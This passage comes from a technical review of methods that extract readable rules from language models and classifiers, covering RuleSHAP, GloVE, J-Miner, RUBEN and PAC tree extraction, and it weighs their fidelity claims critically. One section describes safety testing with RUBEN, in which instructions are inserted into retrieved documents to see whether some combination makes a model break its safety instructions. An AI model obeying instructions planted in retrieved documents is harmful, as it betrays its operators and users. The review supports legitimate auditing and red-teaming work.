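Sovrano does not claim a formal limit on the error this causes, but did check how much the random choice among equally close topics matters. In 24,576 substitutions, the median number of closest topics was one, and about 23% had a tie. The chosen topic's score differed from the average score of the tied topics by 0.012 to 0.030 for subjectivity and 0.035 to 0.044 for sentiment.

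These differences are small, but they reflect ties between topics, not how far a substitute topic is from the mixture it stands in for. Even a single closest topic can be far from that mixture. This is likely with the all-minimum background, which describes a topic that is not positive, negative or neutral. A useful further check would report how far away the substitutes are and whether the weights change if SHAP ignores the distant ones.

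Poor substitutes can also give weight to properties that have no influence. RuleSHAP averages absolute values, so random positive and negative errors add up instead of cancelling out as they would in an ordinary average.

### How RuleSHAP uses the weights

RuleSHAP's second change is to limit each level of a tree to about one property, drawn at random with the SHAP weights as probabilities. A property with a weight of 0.3 comes up at about three levels in ten, while one with a weight of 0.01 rarely appears. The trees are grown with XGBoost, a widely used boosting program that *xrf* also uses to build RuleFit's rules, and XGBoost tries every cut on the drawn property. Sovrano uses 300 trees of at most five levels, a random 80% of the topics for each tree and a minimum weight of 4 for each group, which for squared error means at least four topics.

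The order of the draws does not change the rule in the 25-topic table. If positivity is drawn first, the best cut is still between 2 and 3, and a cut on commonness at the next level completes the same rule.

The third change makes the LASSO charge more for rules about unimportant properties. Each rule j has a weight ρⱼ, the average SHAP weight of the properties it tests, and the regression minimises

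½ Σ (vᵢ − Σ Xᵢⱼwⱼ)² + α Σ |wⱼ| / (ρⱼ + ε)

Here v is the output score, X is the matrix of 0s and 1s, α sets the base penalty on large coefficients, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. With the weights from the example, the planted rule has an average weight of 0.5, so the penalty on its coefficient is twice the base penalty. Adding a test on a property with a weight of 0 lowers the average to 0.33 and raises the penalty to three times the base. The regression therefore favors the rule without the irrelevant test.

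Averaging also makes the penalty favour rules about the single most important property over rules that correctly combine two. A rule about positivity alone has a weight of 0.66, so its penalty is only about 1.5 times the basic one. The penalty does not depend on a rule's thresholds. "Common ≤ 0.7 and positive > 0.5" gets exactly the same penalty as the planted rule, so the SHAP weights cannot help the regression find the right threshold.

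The fourth change is to rank the surviving rules by |w| alone. Sovrano drops the square root because planted behaviours may affect only a few topics. Under RuleFit's formula, a rule that fires on 1% of topics needs a coefficient about five times as large to rank equally with one that fires on half of them. RuleSHAP removes this disadvantage only from the ranking. If the columns stay as 0s and 1s, as in the printed objective, the regression still shrinks the coefficients of rare rules more than those of common ones.

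Ranking by the bare coefficient gives the scores a unit. The score of about 2,006 for GPT-4o's uncommon, positive topics means that, with the other rules held fixed, the surrogate predicts about 2,006 more characters when the rule fires. But a rule based on a few unusually long answers can outrank one that describes thousands of topics, so an auditor should see each rule's support next to its score.

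### What the proof sketches establish

Sovrano offers two short arguments for the use of SHAP weights and presents them as showing benefits under certain conditions, not as guarantees. The first concerns the lottery. Suppose r of the d properties are relevant and a path has L levels, with an independent draw at each. If every property is equally likely, the probability that at least one relevant property comes up is

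1 − (1 − r/d)^L

If the relevant properties have a combined SHAP weight of q, then q replaces r/d. The probability is higher when q is greater than r/d, meaning that SHAP gives the relevant properties more weight than they would get by chance.

For the planted rule, two of eleven properties are relevant and a path has up to five levels. Uniform draws give 1 − (9/11)⁵, or about 63%. If SHAP gives each of the two a weight of 0.3, q is 0.6 and the probability rises to 99%. But one relevant property on a path is not enough for a two-test rule. The same assumptions give the probabilities of more demanding events:

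| What the draws on a five-level path include | Uniform draws | SHAP weight of 0.3 each |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the two relevant properties | 63% | 99% |
| Both relevant properties | 12% | 67% |
| Exactly these two at the first two levels | 1.7% | 18% |
| Only these two at all five levels, each at least once | 0.02% | 7.3% |

The event in the third row, which lets the two-test rule appear at an interior node, would happen in about 5 of 300 trees with uniform draws and about 54 with SHAP weights. The fourth row applies if rules come only from leaves and every branch grows to its full depth. Uniform draws would then almost never produce the rule, while SHAP weights could produce it in about 22 trees. If the weights are right, they therefore help produce a short rule much more than Sovrano's formula suggests. The advantage given by the formula disappears over many paths, because uniform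 draws include a relevant property more than 99.99% of the time with only ten independent paths.

To recover a rule, XGBoost must also find the right thresholds, the LASSO must keep the rule, and the ranking must put it near the top, so none of these probabilities is the probability of recovery. Sovrano makes the same point.

The argument also compares weighted draws with uniform draws, but ordinary RuleFit doesn't draw properties at random and can consider all eleven at every split. In the 25-topic table, this full search finds the planted rule in its first tree without SHAP. Restricting each level to one random property is a handicap, and when Sovrano tried RuleSHAP with uniform draws, it recovered fewer planted rules than RuleFit on all five models. Weighted draws improve on RuleFit only if they more than make up for that handicap. They could do so where the full search keeps choosing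 a correlated but irrelevant property, since random draws sometimes leave that property out.

The second argument treats the weighted regression as an adaptive LASSO, a variant of LASSO that penalizes predictors less if a preliminary analysis found them relevant. Under standard conditions, an adaptive LASSO selects exactly the right predictors as the amount of data grows. The penalty must stay limited for relevant rules and become increasingly strong for irrelevant ones. The relevant effects must also be large enough to detect, and the rules must be distinguishable in the data. Sovrano notes that the argument fails if the SHAP weights are uninformative or misleading.

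The theorem is about rules, but SHAP weights are assigned to properties, so even accurate weights can't distinguish between rules that test the same properties. The planted rule and its wrong neighbour "common ≤ 0.7 and positive > 0.5" test the same two properties, so they get the same penalty however much data there is. RuleSHAP is therefore no better at choosing between them than an ordinary LASSO with the same candidates. The theorem also assumes that the correct rule is among the candidates, which depends on the trees and on which of their nodes become rules.

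RuleSHAP sets the penalty by trying 100 values and comparing them with cross-validation, which fits the model on two thirds of the topics, measures its errors on the remaining third, and repeats this until each third has been held out once. Because this selects the penalty for prediction accuracy, an unnecessary rule will stay in the list if it improves predictions slightly.

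## Agreement studies on text classifiers and LLM judges

Agreement studies test rule extraction on models that contain no planted rule. Researchers fit rules to some of the texts a model labelled, then measure fidelity on held-out texts.

Testing on held-out texts exposes rules that just memorise examples. But a surrogate can still score well because one label is very common or because it has very many rules.

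### What a fidelity figure has to beat

In a widely used collection of 5,574 SMS messages, 747 are spam, so a surrogate that labels every message legitimate will match a good spam filter about 87% of the time. One way to correct for this is to calculate how much of the possible improvement the rules achieve:

gain = (F − M) / (1 − M)

Here F is the fidelity and M is the share of the model's most common label. With M = 0.87, a fidelity of 0.92 gives a gain of 0.38. On a test set with equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages, M is 0.5 and the same fidelity gives a gain of 0.84.

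A surrogate that can use 64 conditions will usually match a model better than one limited to 16, whatever features the conditions test. So a study also has to compare rules of equal size to show that one kind of feature is better than another.

### From grouped words to logic programs

Ramon and colleagues combined words, or Facebook pages, into broader "metafeatures" to avoid the hundreds of rules that single words can require. One metafeature could cover a whole subject, such as machine learning. They then fitted CART trees to the classifier's predictions, using either the metafeatures or the original columns. Across nine data sets, they found that the metafeatures gave explanations with better fidelity. They also measured stability, meaning whether slightly different training sessions produce the same rules. The classifier itself still used single words, so a metafeature can combine words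 that the classifier treats differently.

Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *From large language models to small logic programs*, kept single words but used local explanations to choose them. Their method, GELPE, uses a local explainer to score each word in a text by its effect on a BERT classifier's label. GELPE averages the scores over many texts and keeps the K highest-scoring words for each class. It makes a yes-or-no column for each of these words, and for pairs of them that occur close together in a given order. It then fits a CART tree to BERT's labels and turns each leaf into a rule. The rules form an ordered list, in which each rule applies only if no earlier one did. In the list for YouTube comments, signs of spam include "subscribe" and the misspelling "suscribe".

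The researchers tried seven local explainers, including SHAP and LIME. (LIME removes or replaces words in a text and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in output.) Most pairs of explainers, including these two, showed little or no correlation in their word scores, although they were explaining the same model. GELPE builds a separate program from each explainer, so the choice of explainer can greatly affect how often the program matches the model. With K = 50 on the YouTube comments, the program based on LIME matched BERT on 88.0% of cases and the one based on SHAP on 43.2%. LIME's best result on these comments was 94.0%, with K = 150. On tweets about Hurricane Sandy, which BERT classified by moral values, no program matched it on more than 62.6% of cases.

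Agiollo and colleagues' fidelity tables don't include a baseline that always predicts the most common label. On the SMS collection, their programs with K = 50 scored between 86.2% and 87.4%, about the same as labelling every message legitimate. The best program reached 91.8%.

The programs can also be large. For tweets about the 2016 US election, an explainer based on BERT's attention weights led to 639 rules with about 20 tests each, which matched BERT's output on 58.9% of cases. SHAP led to 16 rules with about four tests each, and these matched BERT more often, on 67.6% of cases.

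In *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024) compared nine tools on a real-world data set, with randomly generated rules and randomly generated word weights as baselines. Feature-based explanations, which give each word a weight, had higher fidelity than rule-based ones. One reason may be that a list of weights can take account of every word, while a short set of rules ignores most of them, so the result need not mean that rules are a poor format. In their user studies, people found global explanations more satisfying and trustworthy than local ones, but less practical.

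### GloVE: rules about concepts

Gajcin and colleagues studied two harm-detection judges, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard. Their method, GloVE, produces rules about concepts, which are short phrases such as "violent language". A separate language model generates reasons for each possible label and condenses them into concepts.

These reasons may be unrelated to the judge's decision, so GloVE checks them. LIME finds the words that most affected the judge, and another language model discards any concept that those words do not support. For the question about cutting off fish heads, the words "cut off" support a concept about cutting off heads, while "fish" and "cooking" support a culinary context. The result is a local explanation of the form "harmful because of these concepts, despite those".

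To combine many local explanations into a global one, GloVE links concepts that occur in the same explanation. It then repeatedly takes a cluster of similar concepts and has a language model suggest names for it. A program called FactReasoner estimates how likely each concept is to entail each name, and GloVE chooses the name that the most concepts entail. It merges only those concepts and keeps their links. For example, a single node can replace "stabbing someone" and "threatening to punch a neighbour" if both entail "physical violence".

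Each remaining concept becomes a rule of the form "harmful if u, despite v₁, v₂ and so on". To apply it, GloVE checks that the prompt contains u and at least one of the concepts listed after "despite". This condition is strange because a culinary context counted against the "harmful" label in the local explanation, but its presence can help trigger that label in the global rule.

Gajcin and colleagues tested the rules on seven collections of prompts, with GELPE for comparison. The table gives fidelity in percent.

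| Collection | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | LlamaGuard: GloVE | LlamaGuard: GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 88 | 61 | 93 | 97 |
| BeaverTails | 71 | 71 | 73 | 73 |
| HarmBench | 98 | 34 | 97 | 99 |
| OpenAIMod | 83 | 71 | 57 | 68 |
| SafeRLHF | 84 | 56 | 70 | 61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 95 | 22 | 97 | 99 |
| XSTest | 74 | 52 | 60 | 63 |

GloVE does much better than GELPE for Granite Guardian, averaging 85% against 52%. For LlamaGuard, GELPE does at least as well as GloVE on six of the seven collections, though GloVE has higher F1 scores on three of those six. F1 combines the share of the judge's "harmful" labels that a surrogate finds with the share of the surrogate's own "harmful" labels that match the judge's.

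The comparison again lacks a majority-class baseline, and other results in the paper suggest that adding one would change how the scores should be interpreted. Without FactReasoner, fidelity to Granite Guardian on SimpleSafetyTests fell from 99% to 0%. With two possible labels, 0% means that the rules gave the opposite label every time. Most likely, the judge called practically every prompt harmful and the reduced rule set called none harmful. A surrogate that always answers "harmful" would then score close to 100%, so GloVE's 95% would not be impressive.

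XSTest shows the problem with a more balanced set of labels. For LlamaGuard, GELPE has a fidelity of 0.63 and an F1 of 0.08, while GloVE has 0.60 and 0.66. These figures are consistent only if the judge labelled about 61% or 62% of the prompts harmless, so both methods have about the same fidelity as always answering "harmless". GELPE hardly ever predicts "harmful", while GloVE predicts it far too often. This calculation assumes that fidelity and F1 describe the same predictions, which may not hold throughout the paper. On HarmBench, for example, GloVE has a fidelity of 0.98 to Granite Guardian and an F1 of 1.0, and one set of predictions could not produce both.

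Removing FactReasoner had mixed effects elsewhere. For Granite Guardian, the paper's text reports lower fidelity on every collection, but its table shows a rise from 93% to 100% on HarmBench. For LlamaGuard, fidelity fell by 45 points on SafeRLHF and rose by 17 on OpenAIMod.

Gajcin and colleagues also tested whether the rules help people predict a judge's labels. They gave 18 coworkers either GloVE or GELPE explanations and asked them to predict the labels for ten XSTest prompts. The GloVE group was right 60% of the time and the GELPE group 58%, which is not a significant difference. Participants rated GloVE as more useful (p = 0.04), but the researchers acknowledge that people struggled to understand its explanations. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either method helped.

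### J-Miner: variables from inside the classifier

*J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes its variables from the classifier's internal activity, while GloVE gets its concepts from a separate language model. The researchers fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, separately for each of six two-label tasks: spam, sentiment, formality, film reviews (IMDB), toxicity and sarcasm.

1. As the classifier reads a text, each of its layers holds a long list of numbers for every token, which is a word or part of a word. A tool called the Jacobian lens converts these numbers into scores for words in the model's vocabulary. J-Miner records the three highest-scoring words at each token in layers 14 to 23.
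2. Each recorded word becomes a yes-or-no variable, which is "on" if the word appears anywhere in the readouts for that text. J-Miner excludes words that name the labels, such as "spam" and "toxic", and variables that are on in fewer than 3% of texts.
3. It ranks the variables by the gap between how often they are on for one predicted label and for the other. Suppose "click" is on for 80% of the messages that the classifier labels spam and 10% of the rest. The gap is 0.7, and the best rule using only this variable has a fidelity of ½ + ½ × 0.7 = 85%, averaged over the two labels.
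4. It keeps the top K variables and fits a surrogate to the classifier's labels. This can be a Boolean rule, with at most five tests joined by "and" and "or", some of which may require a variable to be off. It can also be a scorecard, which adds a weight for each variable that is on and checks whether the total, including a constant, is above zero.

A variable can be on even when the word it is named after isn't in the text. In one comment, the variable "hate" was on because of the words "dark" and "shameless". Across the six tasks, the text contained the variable's name in only 9.8% of activations, so an auditor can't tell whether a variable is on by searching for its name.

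Gao and colleagues include both baselines that the earlier comparisons lacked. Their word rules replace internal readouts with literal words but keep the same number of variables, selection procedure and type of scorecard. The table shows percent fidelity on held-out texts.

| Task | Most common label | Scorecard, 16 literal words | Boolean rule, up to 5 internal variables | Scorecard, 16 internal variables |
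|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 50.0 | 92.3 | 98.0 | 98.3 |
| Sentiment | 56.2 | 62.3 | 81.8 | 84.3 |
| Formality | 51.5 | 78.7 | 94.0 | 95.3 |
| IMDB | 52.2 | 69.8 | 83.3 | 89.5 |
| Toxicity | 57.2 | 61.0 | 89.5 | 90.5 |
| Sarcasm | 54.8 | 66.3 | 69.3 | 75.0 |
| Average | 53.7 | 71.7 | 86.0 | 88.8 |

By the gain formula, the 16 internal variables achieve about 76% of the possible improvement over always predicting the most common label, compared with 39% for the 16 words. A single internal variable reproduces 76.7% of decisions on average.

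Doubling the number of words doesn't close the gap. On the five tasks with enough frequent words for the comparison, 32 words reach 74.6%, while 16 internal variables reach 91.6%. In further tests with six classifiers from four model families on four of the tasks, internal variables beat words every time, by 11.5 to 35.5 points.

The word rules are a fair comparison in size, but they don't capture everything that could be learned from the text, because they exclude words found in fewer than 3% of texts and ignore word order. A separate text model with 33 million parameters, trained directly to copy the classifier, matched 92.8% of its decisions from the text alone, but that model is far too complicated for a person to read.

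### Following the classifier into its mistakes

The six classifiers mislabeled 281 held-out texts, judged by the data sets' own labels. J-Miner's scorecards reproduced 186 of these errors (66.2%), compared with 143 (50.9%) for the word rules. With only two labels, random guessing would reproduce about half, so the word rules were barely better than chance. J-Miner's scorecards matched the classifiers less often on these errors than on the correctly labeled texts, where agreement was about 90%.

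As a control, Gao and colleagues kept the same internal variables but fitted the weights to the true labels instead of the classifier's labels. This scorecard still reproduced 63.7% of the classifier's errors. J-Miner's ability to reproduce errors therefore comes mostly from its variables, which already reflect how the classifier processed the text, and hardly at all from fitting the weights to the classifier's decisions.

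### What happened when words were deleted

The researchers also tested whether the words behind a variable affect the classifier. In each suitable text, they took the active variable that contributed most to the scorecard and deleted the words in which the lens had found it. The scorecard predicts which of the two labels this deletion should shift the classifier toward. For comparison, they deleted the same number of randomly chosen words from the same text.

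The targeted deletions moved the preference in the predicted direction more often on every task. The difference ranged from 6.7 points for sarcasm to 21.5 for toxicity and averaged 12.5. In the comment where "hate" was on, deleting "dark" and "shameless" changed the classifier's output from toxic to non-toxic, while deleting "won" and "best" did not.

Averaged over the tasks, targeted deletions moved the preference as predicted only about 61% of the time, compared with about 48% for random deletions. On IMDB reviews, the targeted rate was 51%. About 37% of the test texts were unsuitable, for example because no variable was on or because the deletion would have removed at least half the words. Gao and colleagues point out that one deletion can switch several variables, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them.

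### J-Miner is not a black-box method

J-Miner needs the classifier's hidden states, so it could not have produced Sovrano's rules for GPT-4o, whose hidden states outsiders cannot access. Gao and colleagues trained a small text model to predict the 16 variables so that the finished scorecard can run without the classifier, but training that text model also requires the hidden states.

Internal access also changes what an auditor can learn from the explanation. In the sentiment task, the variables include "bad" and "worse". A rule that predicts a negative verdict when the classifier's internal activity resembles "bad" nearly restates the verdict, and it does not show which features of the text caused that activity.

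Results at layer 14 partly answer this worry. Reading the label directly from the end of the prompt matched the final decision only 55% to 60% of the time on three tasks, while scorecards built from the readouts at the text's own words in that layer reached 83% to 89%. The variables are therefore not just copies of a finished answer at the end of the prompt, although the classifier's decision may already have been largely formed at the words themselves.

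### Do the features matter more than the rule learner?

The evidence suggests that agreement depends more on the features than on the form of the surrogate. In the J-Miner study, replacing 16 literal words with 16 internal variables raised average fidelity by 17 points, while replacing the Boolean rule with a scorecard raised it by less than three. The scorecard also had more variables, so even that small difference may not be due to its form. These results make Cesarini and colleagues' finding look less like a basic weakness of rules. Similarly, in GELPE's results for YouTube comments, changing the explainer altered fidelity by 45 points with the same tree learner. Ramon and colleagues also improved fidelity by changing only the features.

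Choosing which features to use matters about as much as where they come from. When Gao and colleagues picked 16 internal variables at random from the frequent ones, the typical fidelity was about 68%, slightly below the 72% for carefully selected words. How features are read from the hidden states matters less. On four tasks, average fidelity was 89.9% with the Jacobian lens, 90.8% with a simpler lens and 91.7% with features from a separately trained network.

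None of these studies ran RuleFit or RuleSHAP on the same columns as a single tree, so their results don't show how the three methods rank. The choice of learner may also matter more for exact recovery, where a slightly wrong threshold counts as a failure.

### Why the same labels can have different reasons

GELPE illustrates how little agreement with a model reveals about why it makes its predictions. On tweets about the Baltimore protests, with K = 250, all seven explainers led to programs with fidelities between 92.5% and 95.1%, even though the explainers mostly identified different words as important to BERT's predictions. Fidelity therefore gives almost no basis for choosing between the explanations, and without a majority-class figure, it's unclear how much any of them explains.

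J-Miner's text model shows more directly that a scorecard can agree with a classifier more often while using less accurate information about the classifier's internal activity. Gao and colleagues kept each scorecard fixed but replaced the real internal variables with the text model's predictions of them. All 16 predictions matched the real values for only 18% of texts, and on average almost four were wrong, yet the scorecards' agreement with the classifiers rose from 88.8% to 91.1%. Also training the text model to imitate the classifier's verdict raised agreement to 93.3% but made its predictions of the variables less accurate overall.

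Rules can also match a model on ordinary texts but disagree with it more often when the texts are altered. Gajcin and colleagues added unrelated material to the beginning and end of 100 OpenAIMod prompts. Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 points, while the accuracy of the GloVE rules rose by four. The rules did not reproduce the judge's failures, as a faithful explanation should, though Gajcin and colleagues present the result as evidence that the rules are robust. If the rules and the judge had nearly equal accuracy on these prompts before the change, as they did on the full collection, their accuracies differed by about 32 points afterward. They must then have disagreed on at least 32% of the altered prompts, compared with 17% in the main test.

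## Rules obtained by systematic querying, with guarantees

An agreement study takes its texts from an existing collection, so its results may not hold for inputs outside it. An investigator who can send the model new queries can test a rule more widely. If the rule concerns only a few hundred possible inputs, the investigator can try them all and find any exception. If there are too many to try, the investigator can draw queries at random and calculate the probability that a badly wrong rule would fit all the answers by chance.

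### Checking every combination of documents

Many question-answering systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they look up documents and put them in the language model's prompt. If such a system gives bad medical advice, its operator will want to know which document is responsible. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with rules about which documents are in the prompt.

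Let D be the set of retrieved documents and M(T) the model's answer when the prompt contains only the documents in T. Let O be a check that returns 1 if an answer has the property of interest, such as recommending an ineffective treatment, and 0 otherwise. The check can be a simple comparison of strings or a second language model acting as judge. The retention rule for a set S is valid if

O(M(T)) = 1 for every T with S ⊆ T ⊆ D

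A retention rule is valid if the answer has the property whenever all the documents in S are present, regardless of which others are included. An omission rule is valid if the answer has the property whenever they are all absent. A single exception makes either rule invalid, whereas a surrogate with 95% fidelity may still be a good one. Each rule explains the answers to only one question, because the question stays fixed.

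A rule is minimal if dropping any document from its condition would make the rule invalid. The search for minimal rules starts with all the documents and removes them step by step. Rorseth and colleagues illustrate this with a system that retrieves three documents about treating Long COVID and, because of Document 2, recommends calcium supplements, which are ineffective. The table shows the search through the eight combinations.

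| Documents in the prompt | Ineffective treatment? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | yes | valid rule |
| 1, 2 | yes | valid rule |
| 1, 3 | no | no rule for 1 and 3, for 1 alone, for 3 alone or for the empty set |
| 2, 3 | yes | valid rule |
| 2 | yes | valid rule |
| 1 | not queried | |
| 3 | not queried | |
| none | not queried | |

Four rules are valid, but only the rule for document 2 is minimal, because the other three just add documents to it. The search needed five queries instead of eight. It could skip document 1 alone because a rule about document 1 would also have to hold for documents 1 and 3 together, and that combination had already failed. But the model's answers to the skipped queries remain unknown. It might recommend an ineffective treatment from document 1 alone and a better one once document 3 is added.

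### What an empty result means

Retention rules cannot express a condition such as "document 2 is present and document 3 is absent". If document 3 corrected the error in document 2, and the model followed the correction whenever it was available, the first query, with all three documents, would get a good answer. The search would then stop and return no rules, even though document 2 would still cause bad advice when document 3 was missing.

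This affects how testers should read results from the tool presented in *RUBEN* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2026), which is built around the search. The user picks a question, looks at the retrieved documents and gets the minimal retention rules. The main use demonstrated is safety testing, where a tester adds instructions to some documents and checks whether any combination reliably leads the model to break its safety instructions. Every retention rule has to hold for the full set of documents, so the search returns no rules exactly when the prompt containing all the documents fails to produce the behaviour. Rorseth and colleagues interpret an empty result as a sign that the safeguards worked, but a tester would have to query every combination to rule them all out.

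### How many queries the search saves

Rorseth and colleagues measured the savings on 50 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two documents. They gave GPT-5 Mini between one and ten documents, including irrelevant ones. The retention rules listed documents whose presence always led to a correct answer, and the omission rules listed documents whose absence always led to a wrong one.

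Ten documents have 1,024 combinations. The search needed about 500 queries for the retention rules and about 250 for the omission rules. A combined search took about 750, so it saved few queries over separate searches at this size, though it saved more with fewer documents.

These numbers are surprising if the model uses the documents as intended. Suppose it answers correctly exactly when both necessary documents are present. Of the 1,024 combinations, 256 contain both, and the search for retention rules would query those plus two failures, for a total of 258. An omission rule needs to name only one of the two necessary documents, so 768 combinations give valid rules and the search would take 769 queries. In Rorseth and colleagues' simulation with an error-free model, pruning approached these proportions. GPT-5 Mini showed the opposite pattern because it often answered correctly without the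 necessary documents.

Rorseth and colleagues ran a second experiment with five documents per question and three models (GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5). They compared the rules they found with those expected from HotpotQA's labels. Nearly all the omission rules they found were expected, but they missed many other expected ones. They found nearly all the expected retention rules, but also many unexpected ones.

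Some unexpected rules came from faults in the data. One question was whether the Beastie Boys or The Shins formed first, and supposedly irrelevant documents gave early release dates for Beastie Boys songs. In other cases the model did not follow its instruction to answer "N/A" and guessed, probably from what it had learned in training. An unexpected rule can therefore describe the model correctly even though it contradicts the data set's labels for which documents are needed.

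### When the same prompt gets different answers

A rule that allows no exceptions is fragile if the model's answers vary. With ten documents, a rule about two of them has to hold for all 256 combinations of the other eight. If the model gives the expected answer 99% of the time for each combination, independently, the rule has only about an 8% chance of holding. With five documents, the rule has to hold for eight combinations, and the chance rises to about 92%.

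Rorseth and colleagues tested the effect of randomness by asking for up to ten answers per prompt and using the majority verdict. Precision and recall hardly changed as the number of answers grew. This suggests that randomness matters little for short factual answers with five documents, but larger sets of documents would give random exceptions many more chances to break a rule.

Majority voting also makes the rule describe the usual answer rather than every answer. If a prompt produces an unsafe answer 30% of the time, a vote over ten answers will record it as safe about 85% of the time. For a safety test, it would be better to report how often each combination produced unsafe answers. *RUBEN* has no such measure, though Rorseth and colleagues suggest rules with a minimum confidence level as future work.

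The number of combinations doubles with each extra document, and Rorseth and colleagues regard ten documents as a practical limit. For larger sets, they suggest treating groups of documents as single units, discarding the groups that appear in no minimal rule and splitting the rest. In their example with 50 documents, this finds a rule about two of them in at most 78 queries. However, the final rule has been checked only against documents that remained after the earlier rounds, so a discarded document might still prevent the behaviour in an untested combination.

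### Occupation and gender in 360 sentences

Random sampling avoids this explosion, because the number of queries depends on how much error the investigator will accept. Researchers have tried it on BERT models, which fill in a blank in a sentence.

Blum, Koudijs and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models*, used two kinds of query to study occupational gender bias. A membership query returns the model's classification of one chosen example. An equivalence query checks whether the current rules are right and, if not, returns a counterexample. A language model can't answer equivalence queries, so Blum and colleagues instead searched a batch of random examples for one that the rules got wrong.

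Choosing its own examples helps the algorithm shorten the rules. Suppose a model writes "she" for a nurse born in Africa after 1970 and for a nurse born in Europe before 1875. The algorithm can query the model about a nurse with no birth date or place. If the model still writes "she", the rule needs only the occupation. The algorithm is fast when the model's behaviour is close to a set of "if A and B, then C" rules, but in the worst case its running time grows exponentially.

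*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, applies TREPAC to the same task. The sentences follow the template "[blank] was born [period] in [location] and is a [occupation]". Five periods, nine locations and eight occupations give 360 sentences. The researchers recorded whether each of four models (base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa) preferred "he" or "she" for the blank.

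TREPAC draws random sentences, with repeats allowed, and grows a tree on the model's answers until the tree reaches a size limit or makes few enough errors. The researchers chose the sample sizes so that, with at least 90% probability, the tree would disagree with the model on at most 20% of sentences. For a tree with ten tests and up to ten errors on the sample, the revised version of *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* requires 409 queries, up from 367 in the conference version.

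The 409 draws outnumber the 360 possible sentences, but would cover only about 245 of them if all sentences were equally likely. Checking all 360 would have taken fewer queries and given a certain result. The small number of sentences is still useful for checking the theory, because the researchers could also compare each tree with its model on every sentence. The table shows averages over ten runs.

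| Model | Disagreements out of 360 | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 20.2 | 94.4% |
| BERT-base | 14.5 | 96.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 9.8 | 97.3% |
| BERT-large | 3.2 | 99.1% |

The trees did far better than the guaranteed 80%. They tested occupation more often than birth period or location. Half of the frequent rules that the researchers list link nurses to "she". Rules linking industrialists (18%), footballers (16%) and boxers (12%) to "he" come next, and rules linking fashion designers and dancers to "she" make up 2% each.

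The guarantee alone would not support these findings. Each occupation appears in 45 of the 360 sentences (12.5%), so a tree could be wrong on every sentence about a nurse and still meet the 20% limit. The evidence that the trees describe how the models treat nurses comes from the comparison on all 360 sentences, where even the worst tree averaged about 20 errors.

The guarantee is also doubtful for the largest trees. The sample size depends on the number of possible trees, which the researchers calculate as n²² for n tests and 22 yes-or-no columns. For ten tests, this formula gives 10²², more than the roughly 10²¹ trees found by direct counting. For 18 tests, it gives about 4 × 10²⁷, but counting the tree shapes, the column tested at each node and the leaf labels gives roughly 10³⁸. Some of those trees make identical predictions, but the sample for 18 tests may well still be too small.

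Both studies cover one sentence template. Blum and colleagues mention earlier research in which changing a template's tense altered the measured links between gender and occupation, so the fidelity figures might not hold for "will be born" or for ordinary prose.

### How many random queries are enough?

When a space is too large to check in full, a standard calculation gives the sample size needed. For example, in a yes-or-no version of Sovrano's length task, GPT-4o's explanation of a topic counts as either long or short. Each candidate rule puts one interval on each of the eleven ratings. The planted rule allows 1 to 2 for commonness, 3 to 5 for positivity and 1 to 5 for the other nine. A five-point scale has 15 possible intervals, so there are 15¹¹ candidates, or about 8.6 trillion.

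1. Call a rule bad if it is wrong about more than 5% of topics. A bad rule is right about one randomly drawn topic with a probability below 0.95.
2. It is right about m independently drawn topics with a probability below 0.95ᵐ, which is at most e^(−0.05m).
3. There are at most 15¹¹ bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits all m answers is at most 15¹¹ × e^(−0.05m).
4. Setting this to 5% gives m = (11 ln 15 + ln 20) / 0.05, which is about 656.

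An investigator who finds a rule that fits all 656 answers can therefore be 95% confident that it is wrong about at most 5% of topics. The required sample grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules, so using 22 ratings instead of 11 raises it only to 1,252. But lowering the error limit from 5% to 0.5% takes ten times as many queries.

As with TREPAC, the guarantee covers only inputs drawn the same way as the sample. The calculation also assumes that GPT-4o's long answers follow some rule of this form. They would not if GPT-4o wrote at length about uncommon, positive topics and also about very controversial ones, because a single set of intervals can't express "or". In that case, there may be no candidate that fits every answer. If one does, the bound still holds, because none of the four steps requires the true behaviour to be among the candidates.

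Finally, the model must give the same answer each time it receives the same query. If 2% of answers fall on the wrong side of the length limit by chance, even the correct rule has only about a two-in-a-million chance of fitting all 656 answers. The investigator must then accept a rule with some errors and estimate its error rate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from the true one, shows that about 6,700 queries are enough to estimate every candidate rule's error rate to within five percentage points.

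Extracting a rule from whatever data is available and then testing only that rule on new random topics takes far fewer queries. The factor of 15¹¹ drops out, so 60 correct predictions in a row give the same guarantee as the 656 queries. This works for a rule from any method, including RuleSHAP, as long as the investigator fixes the rule before seeing the test answers and doesn't try several rules until one passes. Querying usually takes most of the time. For the 409-query trees, querying the BERT models took between 11 and 21 minutes, while growing each tree took less than a thousandth of a second.

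### Agreement without the right wording

A rule can meet the bound and still state the wrong condition. Suppose the planted rule is the true one, and a rival rule also requires a technicality of at most 4. The two differ only on uncommon, positive topics with a technicality of 5. If one topic in 1,000 fits that description, there is a 52% chance that 656 random queries include none of them, in which case both rules fit all the answers. The rival is wrong about only 0.1% of topics, so it meets the guarantee, but it is not an exact match for the planted rule.

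A more serious problem is that random queries can miss rare misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves on one topic in 10,000, there is a 94% chance that 656 random queries will all miss it. A rule that never predicts misbehaviour, because its intervals contain no real topic, would then fit every answer.

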